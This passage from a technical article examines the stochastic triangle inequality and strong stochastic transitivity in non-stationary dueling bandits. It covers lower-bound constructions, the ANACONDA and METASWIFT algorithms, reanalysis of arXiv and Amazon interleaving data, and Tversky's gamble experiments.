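The ranking is 1, 2, 3 under A and 3, 2, 1 under B. In both sets, the gap is ε between adjacent items and 1/2 between the first and last, so both satisfy SST but break the STI. Pooling annotators can produce such gaps.

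Option 2 is safe because it trails the winner by only ε in every round. If ε is below 1/√T, it never accumulates significant regret, so no significant shift occurs. For example, with 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.005, a learner that always chose option 2 would have a total regret of 50.

But the learner can't find out that option 2 is safe, because every comparison looks like a fair coin toss. Options 1 and 3 are each best half the time and worst half the time, so their average gap to the winner is 1/4. Since regret averages the two choices in a round, each choice of option 1 or 3 adds 1/8 to the expected regret. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the expected number of times the learner chooses each option, so that N₁ + N₂ + N₃ = 2T. The expected regret is then at least (N₁ + N₃)/8.

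If options 2 and 3 swap roles, option 3 becomes the safe one. The comparisons still look like fair coins, so the learner chooses each option as often as before, and its expected regret is at least (N₁ + N₂)/8. The two bounds add up to (2N₁ + N₂ + N₃)/8, which is at least T/4, so at least one of them is T/8 or more. With 10,000 rounds, that is a regret of at least 1,250.

These are averages over the coin tosses, so some sequence of preferences causes at least this much regret. For every algorithm, there is therefore a sequence without significant shifts on which regret grows in proportion to T. A bound of order √(KLT) would require much slower growth.

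Suk and Agarwal's second construction satisfies the STI but breaks SST. Option 1 loses to both other options by ε in every round, while a coin toss decides which of options 2 and 3 always beats the other. The safe option now ranks last. From best to worst, the adjacent gaps are 1/2 and ε, and the end-to-end gap is ε, although SST would require 1/2. If ε is far below 1/√T, the learner can't distinguish comparisons with option 1 from fair coin tosses in T rounds. The regret is again at least T/8, so neither SST nor the STI is enough alone.

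### Measuring regret against a reference option

When the winner changes at unknown times, a learner can't directly track how far an option falls short of it. With numerical rewards, the learner can compare the option with a reference option instead, because differences in reward add exactly. If b is nearly as good as the best option, and c is nearly as good as b, then c is also nearly as good as the best.

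SST and the STI together make a similar step possible with comparisons. Suk and Agarwal show that, for the current winner w and any options b and c,

Δ_t(w,c) ≤ 2Δ_t(w,b) + Δ_t(b,c).

If b ranks above c, this follows from the STI, even with a factor of 1 instead of 2. If c ranks above b, then Δ_t(b,c) is negative. But by SST, Δ_t(w,b) is at least as large as both Δ_t(w,c) and Δ_t(c,b), so the right side is at least Δ_t(w,b), which is at least Δ_t(w,c).

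For example, if the reference trails the winner by 0.01 and beats c by 0.05, then c trails the winner by at most 0.07. The inequality fails in both constructions when the safe option is the reference. The worse risky option trails the winner by 1/2, but the right side of the inequality is only 3ε in the first and ε in the second.

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, compares two options drawn at random from an active set. It drops an option once its estimated total loss to some other option over an interval is too large to be due to chance. Because a dropped option may later become the best, the algorithm sometimes brings all the options back for a trial period, called a replay. Short replays are more frequent than long ones. When the algorithm has ruled out every option, it starts from scratch.

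Assuming only that each round has a Condorcet winner, ANACONDA's regret is of order K√(ST), ignoring logarithmic factors, when the winner changes S ≥ 1 times. The proof relies on stretches of rounds with the same winner. A replay within such a stretch keeps the winner active, so the algorithm can compare poor options with it. Between significant shifts, however, the winner might change in every round, leaving no such stretches. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore assume SST and the STI, which let them use a temporarily fixed option as the reference and obtain a bound of order K√(LT).

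Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, improves this to √(KLT) under the same conditions, which is better by a factor of √K, or ten with 100 options. No algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. ANACONDA spreads its comparisons over roughly K² pairs, so it has little data on each. METASWIFT instead keeps a candidate, as Interleaved Filter does, and compares it with a random active option in each round. It therefore needs only K totals, one for each option against the sequence of candidates.

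Let s be the safe option, c the candidate and j its random opponent. Applying the inequality twice gives

Δ_t(w,c) + Δ_t(w,j) ≤ 6Δ_t(w,s) + 3Δ_t(s,c) + Δ_t(c,j).

The first term stays small in total because s is safe. The other two involve the candidate, which the learner chooses in every round. An option becomes the new candidate if it builds up a large enough total lead over the candidates, and the algorithm drops an option if the candidates build up such a lead over it. By SST, the true winner leads the dropped option by at least as much, so the algorithm is very unlikely to drop an option that is still safe. It doesn't need to know which option is safe. Like ANACONDA, it uses replays to detect options that improve after it has dropped them.

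METASWIFT doesn't learn the ranking, because the order of the options can change in every round without causing a significant shift. It also handles gradual change. If V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in the winner's preference probabilities, the algorithm's regret is of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suk and Agarwal compared the algorithms in simulations with ten options and 50,000 rounds. They used Bradley–Terry preferences, with each option twice as strong as the next, and shuffled the ranking at each change. The table shows the average regret over 50 runs.

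| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filter | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Interleaved Filter did far better than METASWIFT when preferences stayed fixed, so allowing for change makes performance much worse when none occurs. But after only four changes, Interleaved Filter did almost as badly as choosing at random. The simulated preferences satisfy the STI in every round, so the simulations don't show how METASWIFT performs when the STI fails.

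### What the impossibility covers

Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret for all sequences with few significant shifts if it may assume only SST, or only the STI. They also write that sublinear regret is impossible outside the class of preferences that satisfy both conditions, which is a broader claim than they prove. Some preferences that break one of the conditions can still be learned. For example, gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 break the STI, but if they never change, an algorithm such as RUCB can find the best option.

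The lower bound also depends on the winner changing very often, in about half of all rounds. At that rate, ANACONDA's upper bound of K√(ST) exceeds T, so the two bounds don't contradict each other. If the winner changed only ten times, ANACONDA's bound would grow as √T even without SST or the STI.

The construction also violates the STI by a wide margin. Preferences A and B satisfy the relaxed STI only if λ is at least 1/(4ε), which is more than √T/4. For 10,000 rounds, λ must be above 25. Any fixed limit on λ therefore rules out the construction once T is large enough. The reference inequality also holds under SST and the relaxed STI, as Δ_t(w,c) ≤ 2λΔ_t(w,b) + λΔ_t(b,c), although Suk and Agarwal don't extend their full guarantee to this case.

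Finally, the learner gets only one comparison per round. The construction could describe a search engine whose users come at random from two groups with opposite tastes. If the engine could run the same comparison twice with each user, it would soon detect that the two answers always agree when options 1 and 3 are compared, but only about half the time when option 2 is involved.

### Other benchmarks and recent results

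In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), Suk and Agarwal changed the benchmark to the Borda winner, the option with the highest Borda score. An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other options. They achieve regret of order (KLT²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L now counts significant shifts in the Borda winner. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because option 2 isn't safe by this measure. In the first construction, option 2's Borda score is always about 0.17 below the best, if an option's comparison with itself counts as a tie.

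They also allow the score to give some opponents more weight than others. With all the weight on the Condorcet winner, the winner's score minus another option's score equals the gap between those two options. This lets them analyse Condorcet regret with methods developed for Borda scores. The resulting bounds improve on earlier ones when there are many options or many unimportant changes of winner.

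These results assume general identifiability: the best option does at least as well against every opponent as any other option does. The best option then has the highest score whatever the weights. SST implies this condition, but the STI neither implies it nor follows from it. Gaps of ε, ε and 1/2 satisfy general identifiability but break the STI. The replicable-learner example, with gaps of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.30, satisfies the STI but breaks general identifiability, because the second option beats the third by 0.45 and the best option beats it by only 0.30. Both lower-bound constructions satisfy general identifiability, so it can't replace SST and the STI in the √(KLT) guarantee.

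Later work also avoids the STI by changing the benchmark or limiting what can change. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses Borda scores to handle cyclic preferences and studies problems in which the learner's choices affect later situations. It proves that regret in this setting must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) achieves regret of order √(KT) without assuming SST or the STI, even if an adversary changes the preferences, as long as the Condorcet winner stays the same.

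A utility scale can also replace the STI. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) considers a continuous space of options, such as the settings of a recommendation system. Each option has a numerical loss, and the losses can change arbitrarily between rounds as long as they remain convex and don't change too steeply from one option to the next. The learner picks a random direction, compares two points on opposite sides of its current choice along that direction, and uses the answer to estimate which way the loss falls.

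The algorithm's regret is of order T^(3/4)√(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the benchmark moves and D is the width of the space. Lu and colleagues measure regret in losses, whose differences add exactly, so they don't need a triangle inequality for preference gaps. But they need the link function to have a known, nonzero slope where the two losses are equal, which excludes the quadratic link because it is flat there.

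## What comparisons from live systems show

The first field evidence on the STI came from search engines. Engineers often compare two rankings of search results by interleaving them, which means mixing both into one list, showing it to a user, and picking the ranking with more clicks as the winner. In a common version, the engine fills the list in rounds. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each round, and each ranking contributes its highest result that isn't on the list yet. A click counts for the ranking that contributed the result.

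The usual alternative is an A/B test, which shows each ranking to a separate random group of users and compares the groups' average clicks or purchases. Interleaving needs much less traffic because every user sees results from both rankings for the same query, so differences between users largely cancel. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a sixtyfold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests in ten experiments.

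Interleaving measures each ranking only against a particular opponent, so the raw results can't directly order three or more rankings. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and uses weak transitivity as the extra condition needed to link the pairs. Weak transitivity follows from a stronger condition, a version of SST for average effects, which the paper credits to *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012).

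The size of a gap also depends on how engineers treat queries for which both rankings return the same results. Suppose ranking 1 is a copy of ranking 3 with a fix that changes the results for 2% of queries, and it wins 80% of the comparisons on those queries. If the engineers leave out the other queries, the gap is 0.30. If they keep the other queries and each ranking wins half of them, the gap is only 0.006. Leaving them out can therefore produce a large gap between two nearly identical rankings. As with the two trips to Paris, the STI then fails if an unrelated ranking falls between the two and nearly ties with each.

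### Six rankings on arXiv.org

Yue and Joachims published the gaps among six rankings, A to F, from interleaving experiments on the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers. Each number is the gap of the row ranking over the column ranking.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | | | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
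| D | | | | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| E | | | | | 0.01 |

The original has two misprints. The A–F gap appears as "011", but it should be 0.11 because the entry for F against A is −0.11. The B–D gap is 0.06 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, although the two should match. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reprints the numbers as probabilities and uses the average, 0.05, for B–D. Its other entries agree with the table above. Its numbers come from the original, so the agreement rules out misreadings but doesn't confirm the measurements.

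Yue and Joachims write that these preferences follow the ranking A to F, satisfy relaxed SST with γ = 1.5, and satisfy the STI. The printed numbers show that the claim about the STI is wrong. Of the 20 triples formed from the six rankings, eight break the STI, four break SST and eight satisfy both. The table lists the twelve failures.

| Triple | Intermediate gaps | End-to-end gap | Floor from SST | Ceiling from the STI | Result |
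|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | breaks the STI by 0.05 |
| A, D, E | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | breaks the STI by 0.03 |
| A, D, F | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | breaks the STI by 0.07 |
| B, C, E | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | breaks the STI by 0.02 |
| B, D, F | 0.06, 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | breaks the STI by 0.04 |
| B, E, F | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | breaks the STI by 0.01 |
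| C, D, F | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | breaks the STI by 0.02 |
| C, E, F | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | breaks the STI by 0.04 |
| A, B, D | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | breaks SST by 0.02 |
| A, C, D | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | breaks SST by 0.01 |
| C, D, E | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | breaks SST by 0.03 |
| D, E, F | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | breaks SST by 0.04 |

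The misprint in the B–D gap makes little difference. The same eight triples break the STI whether the gap is 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06, though at 0.04 the triple B, C, D would also break SST.

Rounding can put each printed gap off by up to 0.005, so the excess over the ceiling can be off by up to 0.015. That is enough to explain the STI failure of B, E, F but none of the other seven. Rounding might also hide failures in the triples A, C, F; A, E, F; and B, C, F, which satisfy the STI by 0.01 or less. It can't create an SST failure, because SST depends on the order of the gaps and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

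Beat-the-Mean, the algorithm in the same paper, needs both conditions only for triples that contain the best ranking, but three of those ten triples violate the STI. The relaxed STI holds for all ten if λ is at least 2.75, the value required by the triple A, D, F, and for all 20 triples if λ is at least 3. Yue and Joachims relax SST rather than the STI because they consider SST easier to violate, but in their own table the STI fails twice as often as SST.

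These failures do little harm to Beat-the-Mean, which relies on the best option's average score being well above the worst one's. Against all six rankings, with each ranking's comparison with itself counted as a tie, A averages 0.560 and F averages 0.453. The difference is 0.107, slightly less than the 0.11 the STI would guarantee. The triple A, D, F violates the inequality by 0.07, but A, B, F and A, E, F satisfy it with a combined margin of 0.05, which offsets most of the violation. Once the algorithm has dropped F, the difference between A and E is 0.098, and the guarantee would again be 0.11, so detecting the difference takes about 26% more comparisons than the guarantee implies. In the remaining rounds, the difference is at least as large as the STI would guarantee.

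Learners that don't assume the STI also handle these preferences without difficulty. Komiyama and colleagues calculate which opponent each ranking should be compared with to rule it out with the least regret. In the arXiv.org data, that opponent is always A, even for D, which loses to B by more than it loses to A. They also prove that, for large T, the lower bound on regret is the same whether a learner can assume a full ordering or only a Condorcet winner.

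### Telling a violation from noise

Yue and Joachims's table has no sample sizes or error bars, so sampling error might explain some of the failures. With n comparisons per pair, the variance of an observed gap near zero is about 0.25/n. The excess, Δ(i,k) − Δ(i,j) − Δ(j,k), combines three independent gaps, so its variance is about 0.75/n and its standard error is about 0.87/√n. An excess of 0.05 equals two standard errors when n is about 1,200, or 3,600 comparisons for the whole triple. An excess of 0.07 reaches two standard errors at about 600 comparisons per pair, and an excess of 0.01 at about 30,000.

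These figures are minimums. If the true excess is 0.05, then with 1,200 comparisons per pair the measured excess will be above two standard errors only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,400 comparisons per pair. Searching 20 triples for the worst failure also requires a stricter threshold, about 2.8 standard errors, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

The eight failures are also not independent pieces of evidence, because triples share pairs. The D–F gap of 0.00 appears in three of them and in one SST failure. If the true gap were 0.05, the triples (B, D, F), (C, D, F) and (D, E, F) would satisfy both conditions, and the excess in (A, D, F) would shrink from 0.07 to 0.02. With 400 comparisons per pair, an error of 0.05 is two standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest error among 15 gaps.

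A joint test of the linear link uses all 15 gaps. This model assumes that each ranking has a score and that every true gap is the difference between two scores, so it satisfies SST and meets the STI with equality. The scores that best fit the arXiv.org data, taking the B–D gap as 0.05, are 0.060, 0.038, 0.002, −0.015, −0.038 and −0.047 for A to F. After adjusting for the number of fitted scores, the root-mean-square difference between the observed gaps and the model's is about 0.024. Sampling error alone would produce differences of this size with about 450 comparisons per pair. A chi-square test of fit would reject the model at the 5% level only if each pair had more than about 830 comparisons.

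Unless the experiments were larger than that, sampling error could have produced all twelve failures even if the true preferences satisfy both conditions. If the experiments were much larger, at least some of the departures from the linear model are real.

Sampling error also makes the STI appear to fail more often than SST. If true gaps add up exactly, every triple has an even chance of appearing to break the STI, however many comparisons there are, so eight failures in 20 triples would be ordinary. Apparent SST failures are less likely because they require errors larger than the smaller of the two true intermediate gaps. The same bias affects any data with weak preferences, since the standard models all predict end-to-end gaps close to the maximum the STI allows. The counts in the arXiv.org data therefore don't establish that the STI fails more often than SST, but they don't support the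 opposite claim either.

### Formal tests

A live system could test its assumptions while it learns. Haddenhorst and colleagues develop a method for testing weak transitivity this way. In its passive form, a dueling bandit algorithm chooses the pairs as usual while a separate test monitors the results. In its active form, the test chooses the pairs in order to finish sooner.

In the passive form, a good learner soon stops comparing poor options with each other, so the test gets little data on those pairs. Haddenhorst and colleagues note that the system can fix this by replacing the learner's choice at step t with a random pair, with probability 1/t. Every pair then keeps receiving comparisons, but the system overrides the learner less and less often.

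If every gap is larger than h, testing weak transitivity among m options takes on the order of m²/h² comparisons in the worst case. A minimum gap doesn't help with the stronger forms of transitivity, because the gaps can all be large and still lie exactly on the boundary of the condition.

For the STI, a tolerance avoids this boundary problem. A test can try to distinguish an excess of zero or less from an excess of at least 0.05, rather than from any excess above zero. This requires a finite number of comparisons. The 2,400 per pair calculated above is enough for one triple, with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a violation of that size.

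Finding no violation is weak evidence that a condition holds, since a small experiment rarely finds one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) therefore uses the opposite null hypothesis, that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it gives positive evidence of transitivity. The test also doesn't require Haddenhorst and colleagues' assumption that no preference probability is exactly one half.

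The same reversal is almost useless for the exact STI when preferences are weak. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true and both intermediate gaps are 0.05. The end-to-end gap is then 0.099, which is only 0.001 below the ceiling, and detecting that difference takes about three million comparisons per pair. Showing that the triple satisfies the relaxed STI with λ = 1.5 takes only about 2,100. A realistic experiment can therefore bound λ but can't confirm that λ is 1.

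### Ten rankings at Amazon

Bi and colleagues used interleaving to compare all 45 pairs of ten rankings in Amazon's product search. They counted a result only if it was significant at a level of 0.1/45, which keeps the chance of any false result among the 45 pairs below 10%. The significant results contained no cycles and put one ranking at the top, followed by a group of five, a single ranking, a group of two, and a single ranking at the bottom. Bi and colleagues estimate that A/B tests would have needed more than three times the time and 2.5 times the traffic.

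This result supports weak transitivity, though only for differences large enough to reach significance. A cycle within the group of five would have gone unnoticed. Bi and colleagues don't print the 45 gaps, so nobody can repeat the triple-by-triple check on them.

Their comparison of interleaving with A/B tests has more bearing on the STI. In an A/B test, each ranking has its own average, such as purchases per session, so the difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Interleaving results don't have to add up this way, because each result depends on both rankings. But across 75 search engine changes that Amazon tested with both methods, Bi and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between the two measurements, which they fit with a line through zero. If the relationship were exact, interleaving effects would add up too.

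These effects are differences in clicks or purchases, while the STI concerns probabilities. Bi and colleagues show that a normal curve converts the effects into probabilities if sample sizes and variances are about the same for every pair, and they use this to derive SST. If the effects are also additive, the result is the Thurstone model with equal noise, so the STI also holds.

The assumption of equal variances is the weak point. Two similar rankings produce the same outcome in most sessions, so the variance of their difference is small, and a modest average effect can become a large gap. The moderate utility model breaks the STI in this situation. The linear relationship is also only approximate. For one new change, Bi and colleagues predicted an A/B effect of −0.32% on one measure of user behaviour and observed −0.15%, with a 95% interval from −0.42% to 0.12%.

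### Games and sports

The Elo system used for chess ratings is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, so its predicted scores always satisfy the STI. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% on average, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 200 points should give 76%. Two steps of 100 points have gaps of 0.14 each and an end-to-end gap of 0.26, just below the STI's limit of 0.28. Once each step is about 190 points, the intermediate gaps add up to 0.5, the largest gap possible, and the STI can't fail. Only closely matched players could violate it, and detecting a violation among them would take the most games.

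Individual players rarely meet often enough to test either condition. Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer had one of the longest three-way rivalries in tennis. Djokovic won 31 of 60 matches against Nadal, Nadal won 24 of 40 against Federer, and Djokovic won 27 of 50 against Federer. These win rates are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.04 above one half, so the triple breaks SST and satisfies the STI. But the SST shortfall of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between the Djokovic-Federer gap and the sum of the other two, which the STI limits to zero, has a standard error of 0.12. Even with 150 matches, an STI violation would have to be about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance.

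The records also combine matches on different surfaces. Nadal won 14 of his 16 matches against Federer on clay, but only 10 of the 24 on other surfaces. His overall gap of 0.10 therefore depends on how often they met on clay, and the other two pairs played on different mixes of surfaces.

Search experiments have the same problem if engineers test different pairs in different weeks. Pooling people who order the items the same way preserves the STI only if each person makes the same share of the comparisons for every pair. Suppose careful users have gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.19 among three rankings, and careless users have gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. Both groups satisfy the STI. If careless users compare the neighbouring rankings and careful users compare the first with the third, the recorded gaps are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.19, and the last is nearly five times the 0.04 that the STI allows. More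 data won't remove this error, but running all the pairs at the same time and assigning users to them at random will.

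## What controlled experiments with people show

In a laboratory, one person can face the same pair of options many times, in random order and mixed with other pairs, so the choice proportions describe that person rather than a changing crowd of users. Most of these experiments look for cycles and other failures of transitivity, in which the end-to-end gap is too small, so they don't report on the STI. Some publish their choice proportions, which are enough to check it.

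### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce preference cycles. Each offered a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Probability of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Expected value | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

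People saw each gamble's prize as a number but its probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. For gambles further apart, the difference is easy to see, so the same people would switch to the better chance of winning. They would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

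Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. They saw each of the ten pairs four times per session, or 20 times in total. Tversky concluded that six of the eight violated weak transitivity, all in the direction he had predicted.

In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening, and their choices formed cycles in 31% of triples. The best-fitting transitive probabilities would have produced cycles in 20%. When shown his own cycles, one student said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

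For the gambles, Tversky printed every participant's proportions. Each person's ten pairs form ten triples, so there are 80 in all.

| Result | Number of triples |
|---|---|
| Cycle | 22 |
| Contains a tie, so has no strict ranking | 9 |
| Breaks SST | 35 |
| Breaks the STI | 1 |
| Satisfies both | 13 |

The design makes the count lopsided. For someone who follows Tversky's pattern, the preference for the larger prize weakens as the gambles move apart. Between the two gambles furthest apart, the preference is either weak enough to violate SST or reversed, which creates a cycle.

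### One person who may break the STI

Participant 4 produced the only STI failure, choosing e over c 60% of the time, c over a 55% of the time, and e over a 95% of the time. The gaps from one half are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.45, so the gap between e and a exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.30. With 20 choices per pair, this excess has a standard error of about 0.16. It is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a violation because it is the largest excess among 49 ranked triples.

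A model that uses all ten pairs gives a more precise answer. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) assume that the log-odds of choosing one gamble over another change linearly with the number of steps between them. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. Participant 4 chose the larger prize 68% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 40% at two steps, 15% at three and 5% at four. Fitting the model to these 200 choices gives log-odds of about 1.21d − 1.97 for choosing the gamble with the better chance of winning, where d is the number of steps.

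Participant 4's fitted log-odds of choosing the gamble with the better chance are 0.45 at two steps and 2.87 at four steps. In the Bradley–Terry model log-odds add exactly, so two two-step comparisons would give 0.90 at four steps. The fitted four-step value is 1.97 higher because the participant's preference for a larger prize counts against the better chance in each of the two shorter comparisons, but only once in the long one. As choice probabilities minus one half, the fitted gaps are 0.11 and 0.11 for the shorter comparisons and 0.45 for the long one. The long gap exceeds the ceiling, which is the sum of the two shorter gaps, by 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.07.

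This is much stronger evidence, but it depends on the straight line being right and on the choices being independent. It also comes from one person out of eight, picked after looking at the results.

The model explains why no other participant shows a similar STI failure. Such a failure needs two consecutive comparisons in which the person already favours the better chance of winning. With five gambles, someone who switches between one and two steps can produce it only with a, c and e, and someone who switches later can't produce it at all. Only Participant 4 preferred both e to c and c to a.

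### Cycles in people whose preferences vary

A cycle in one person's totals can come from transitive rankings that change over time, as with the advisor who picks the nearest meeting place. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether such changes could explain Tversky's results. For five options, changing transitive rankings can produce a given set of choice probabilities exactly when every triple satisfies the older triangle inequality of choice theory, which sets a minimum for the end-to-end probability.

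Participant 3 is the clearest exception, choosing b over d 65% of the time and d over e every time. Any mixture of transitive rankings would then put b over e at least 65% of the time, but this participant did so only 40% of the time. Six participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but only participant 3 did so by a statistically significant amount.

The number of broken inequalities was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Participant 1 broke six, with a p-value of 0.34, while participant 5 broke one, with a p-value of 0.20. Several small failures can be easier to attribute to chance than a single larger one, and the same applies to counts of triples that break SST or the STI.

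Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 20 choices per pair in each set. Two of the 54 tests were significant at the 5% level, both for the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations.

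Ranyard and colleagues analysed Tversky's data and four replications, including this one, and reached a different conclusion. Individual data exist for 90 of the 116 people in those experiments. For 41 of the 90, a Bayesian analysis strongly favoured a model that violates weak transitivity over a model with no constraints. For 27, it strongly favoured a model that breaks the choice-theory inequality. Where earlier choices by the same people could be used to predict who would violate weak transitivity, the prediction held for 20 of 29.

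The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Regenwetter and colleagues test whether the data rule out transitive rankings, while Ranyard and colleagues compare several specific models to see which describes the data best. With 20 choices per pair, a transitive model and an intransitive one can both fit the same person's choices well.

Other critics questioned the statistical assumptions. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's analysis, which didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, examines Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person draws a preference at random for each choice.

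That assumption also affects the precision of the STI check. Suppose participant 4's preferences changed only between weekly sessions, and the four answers to each pair within a session always matched. Twenty choices would then give only as much information as five. The standard error in the fitted model would double to 0.14, and the excess of 0.22 would no longer be significant.

Some cycles are harder to attribute to chance or changing tastes. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries around the fact that "more likely to pay more" is not transitive. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 dollars on average, but A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in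 a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference among their lotteries.

The STI can fail when one person's ranking changes between occasions, even if their preferences are consistent on each occasion, just as it can when rankings differ between people.

### Similar options and clear advantages

Testing for STI failures requires a different kind of experiment, in which people can easily tell the best and worst options apart but struggle to compare either with the middle one. Similarity between two options can make them easier to tell apart. Tversky points out that if one option is slightly better on every attribute, comparing the options attribute by attribute makes its advantage obvious, whereas judging each option separately could obscure it.

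To measure how much similarity helps, researchers need to separate the difficulty of a comparison from the difference in value. Si describes an approach that Tversky and Russo used in 1969. If the researcher already knows which option is better, the frequency of wrong answers indicates how hard the comparison is. If two pairs differ equally in value but people make fewer mistakes on one, that pair must be easier to compare. Enke and Shubatt applied this idea to lotteries in 2023 by asking people which lottery had the higher expected value instead of which they would choose.

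Work on comparison difficulty has concentrated on the grades of transitivity, but the same kind of task could also test the STI. Suppose people judge which of two shapes has the larger area. Shapes i and k look alike, with i slightly larger, and j has a very different shape. If j ranks between them, the two intermediate gaps add up to

Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k) = p(i,j) − p(k,j).

The right side is how much the win rate against j rises when i replaces k. The STI requires this rise to be at least as large as the amount by which i's win rate against k exceeds 50%. Suppose people correctly judge i to be larger than k 90% of the time, but i beats j only 55% of the time and k beats j 45% of the time. The rise is then 0.10 and the direct gap is 0.40, which violates the STI.

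The experimenter can also enlarge j gradually until it ranks between the other two. That solves the main practical problem with the small-bonus example, where the inequality fails only if the dissimilar option falls in the middle. About 50 judgments per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.30, so one person could complete the experiment in an afternoon.

Similarity judgments can also produce cycles. In an experiment in *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997), people reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. No ranking of A, B and C fits these judgments, so the stochastic triangle inequality doesn't apply to them.

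### Snacks and distorted images

Many experiments collect only one answer per person for each pair and pool the answers. Si analyses two such experiments. In the first, by Clithero, 31 people chose between all 136 pairs of 17 snacks. In the second, by Prashnani and colleagues, people saw a reference image with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the reference. The experiment used 40 reference images, each with 15 distorted versions, and collected 40 answers for every pair.

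The table shows how often triples in the pooled data fail each grade of transitivity. For comparison, it includes the 71 triples without ties from Tversky's eight screened participants, with each person's data considered separately.

| Data | Triples | Fail weak transitivity | Fail moderate transitivity | Fail SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles, individual choices | 71 | 31% | 69% | 80% |
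| Snacks, pooled over people | 680 | 4.0% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Distorted images, pooled over people | 22,400 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 29.8% |

Tversky chose both his gambles and his participants to produce violations of weak transitivity, so his results are weak evidence of how often ordinary choices violate it. He lists seven earlier experiments on preferences that found no significant violation.

The rates for pooled data also include sampling error. Suppose the true gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, which satisfy both SST and the STI. With 31 independent answers per pair, the observed gaps would break SST nearly half the time. Weak transitivity fails much less often by chance, except when the options are almost tied. In one of Si's near-ties, 58% of people chose M&M's over fruit snacks, 58% chose fruit snacks over Reese's, and 58% chose Reese's over M&M's. Each gap in this cycle is 0.08, with a standard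 error of 0.09.

Economists might attribute the SST failures to some options being too complex to compare easily. Si tests a simpler explanation, that people have different tastes. The model allows each person's choices to be partly random but requires them to satisfy SST. For three options, some mixture of such people can produce the observed probabilities if and only if those probabilities satisfy the choice-theory triangle inequality in every order of the options.

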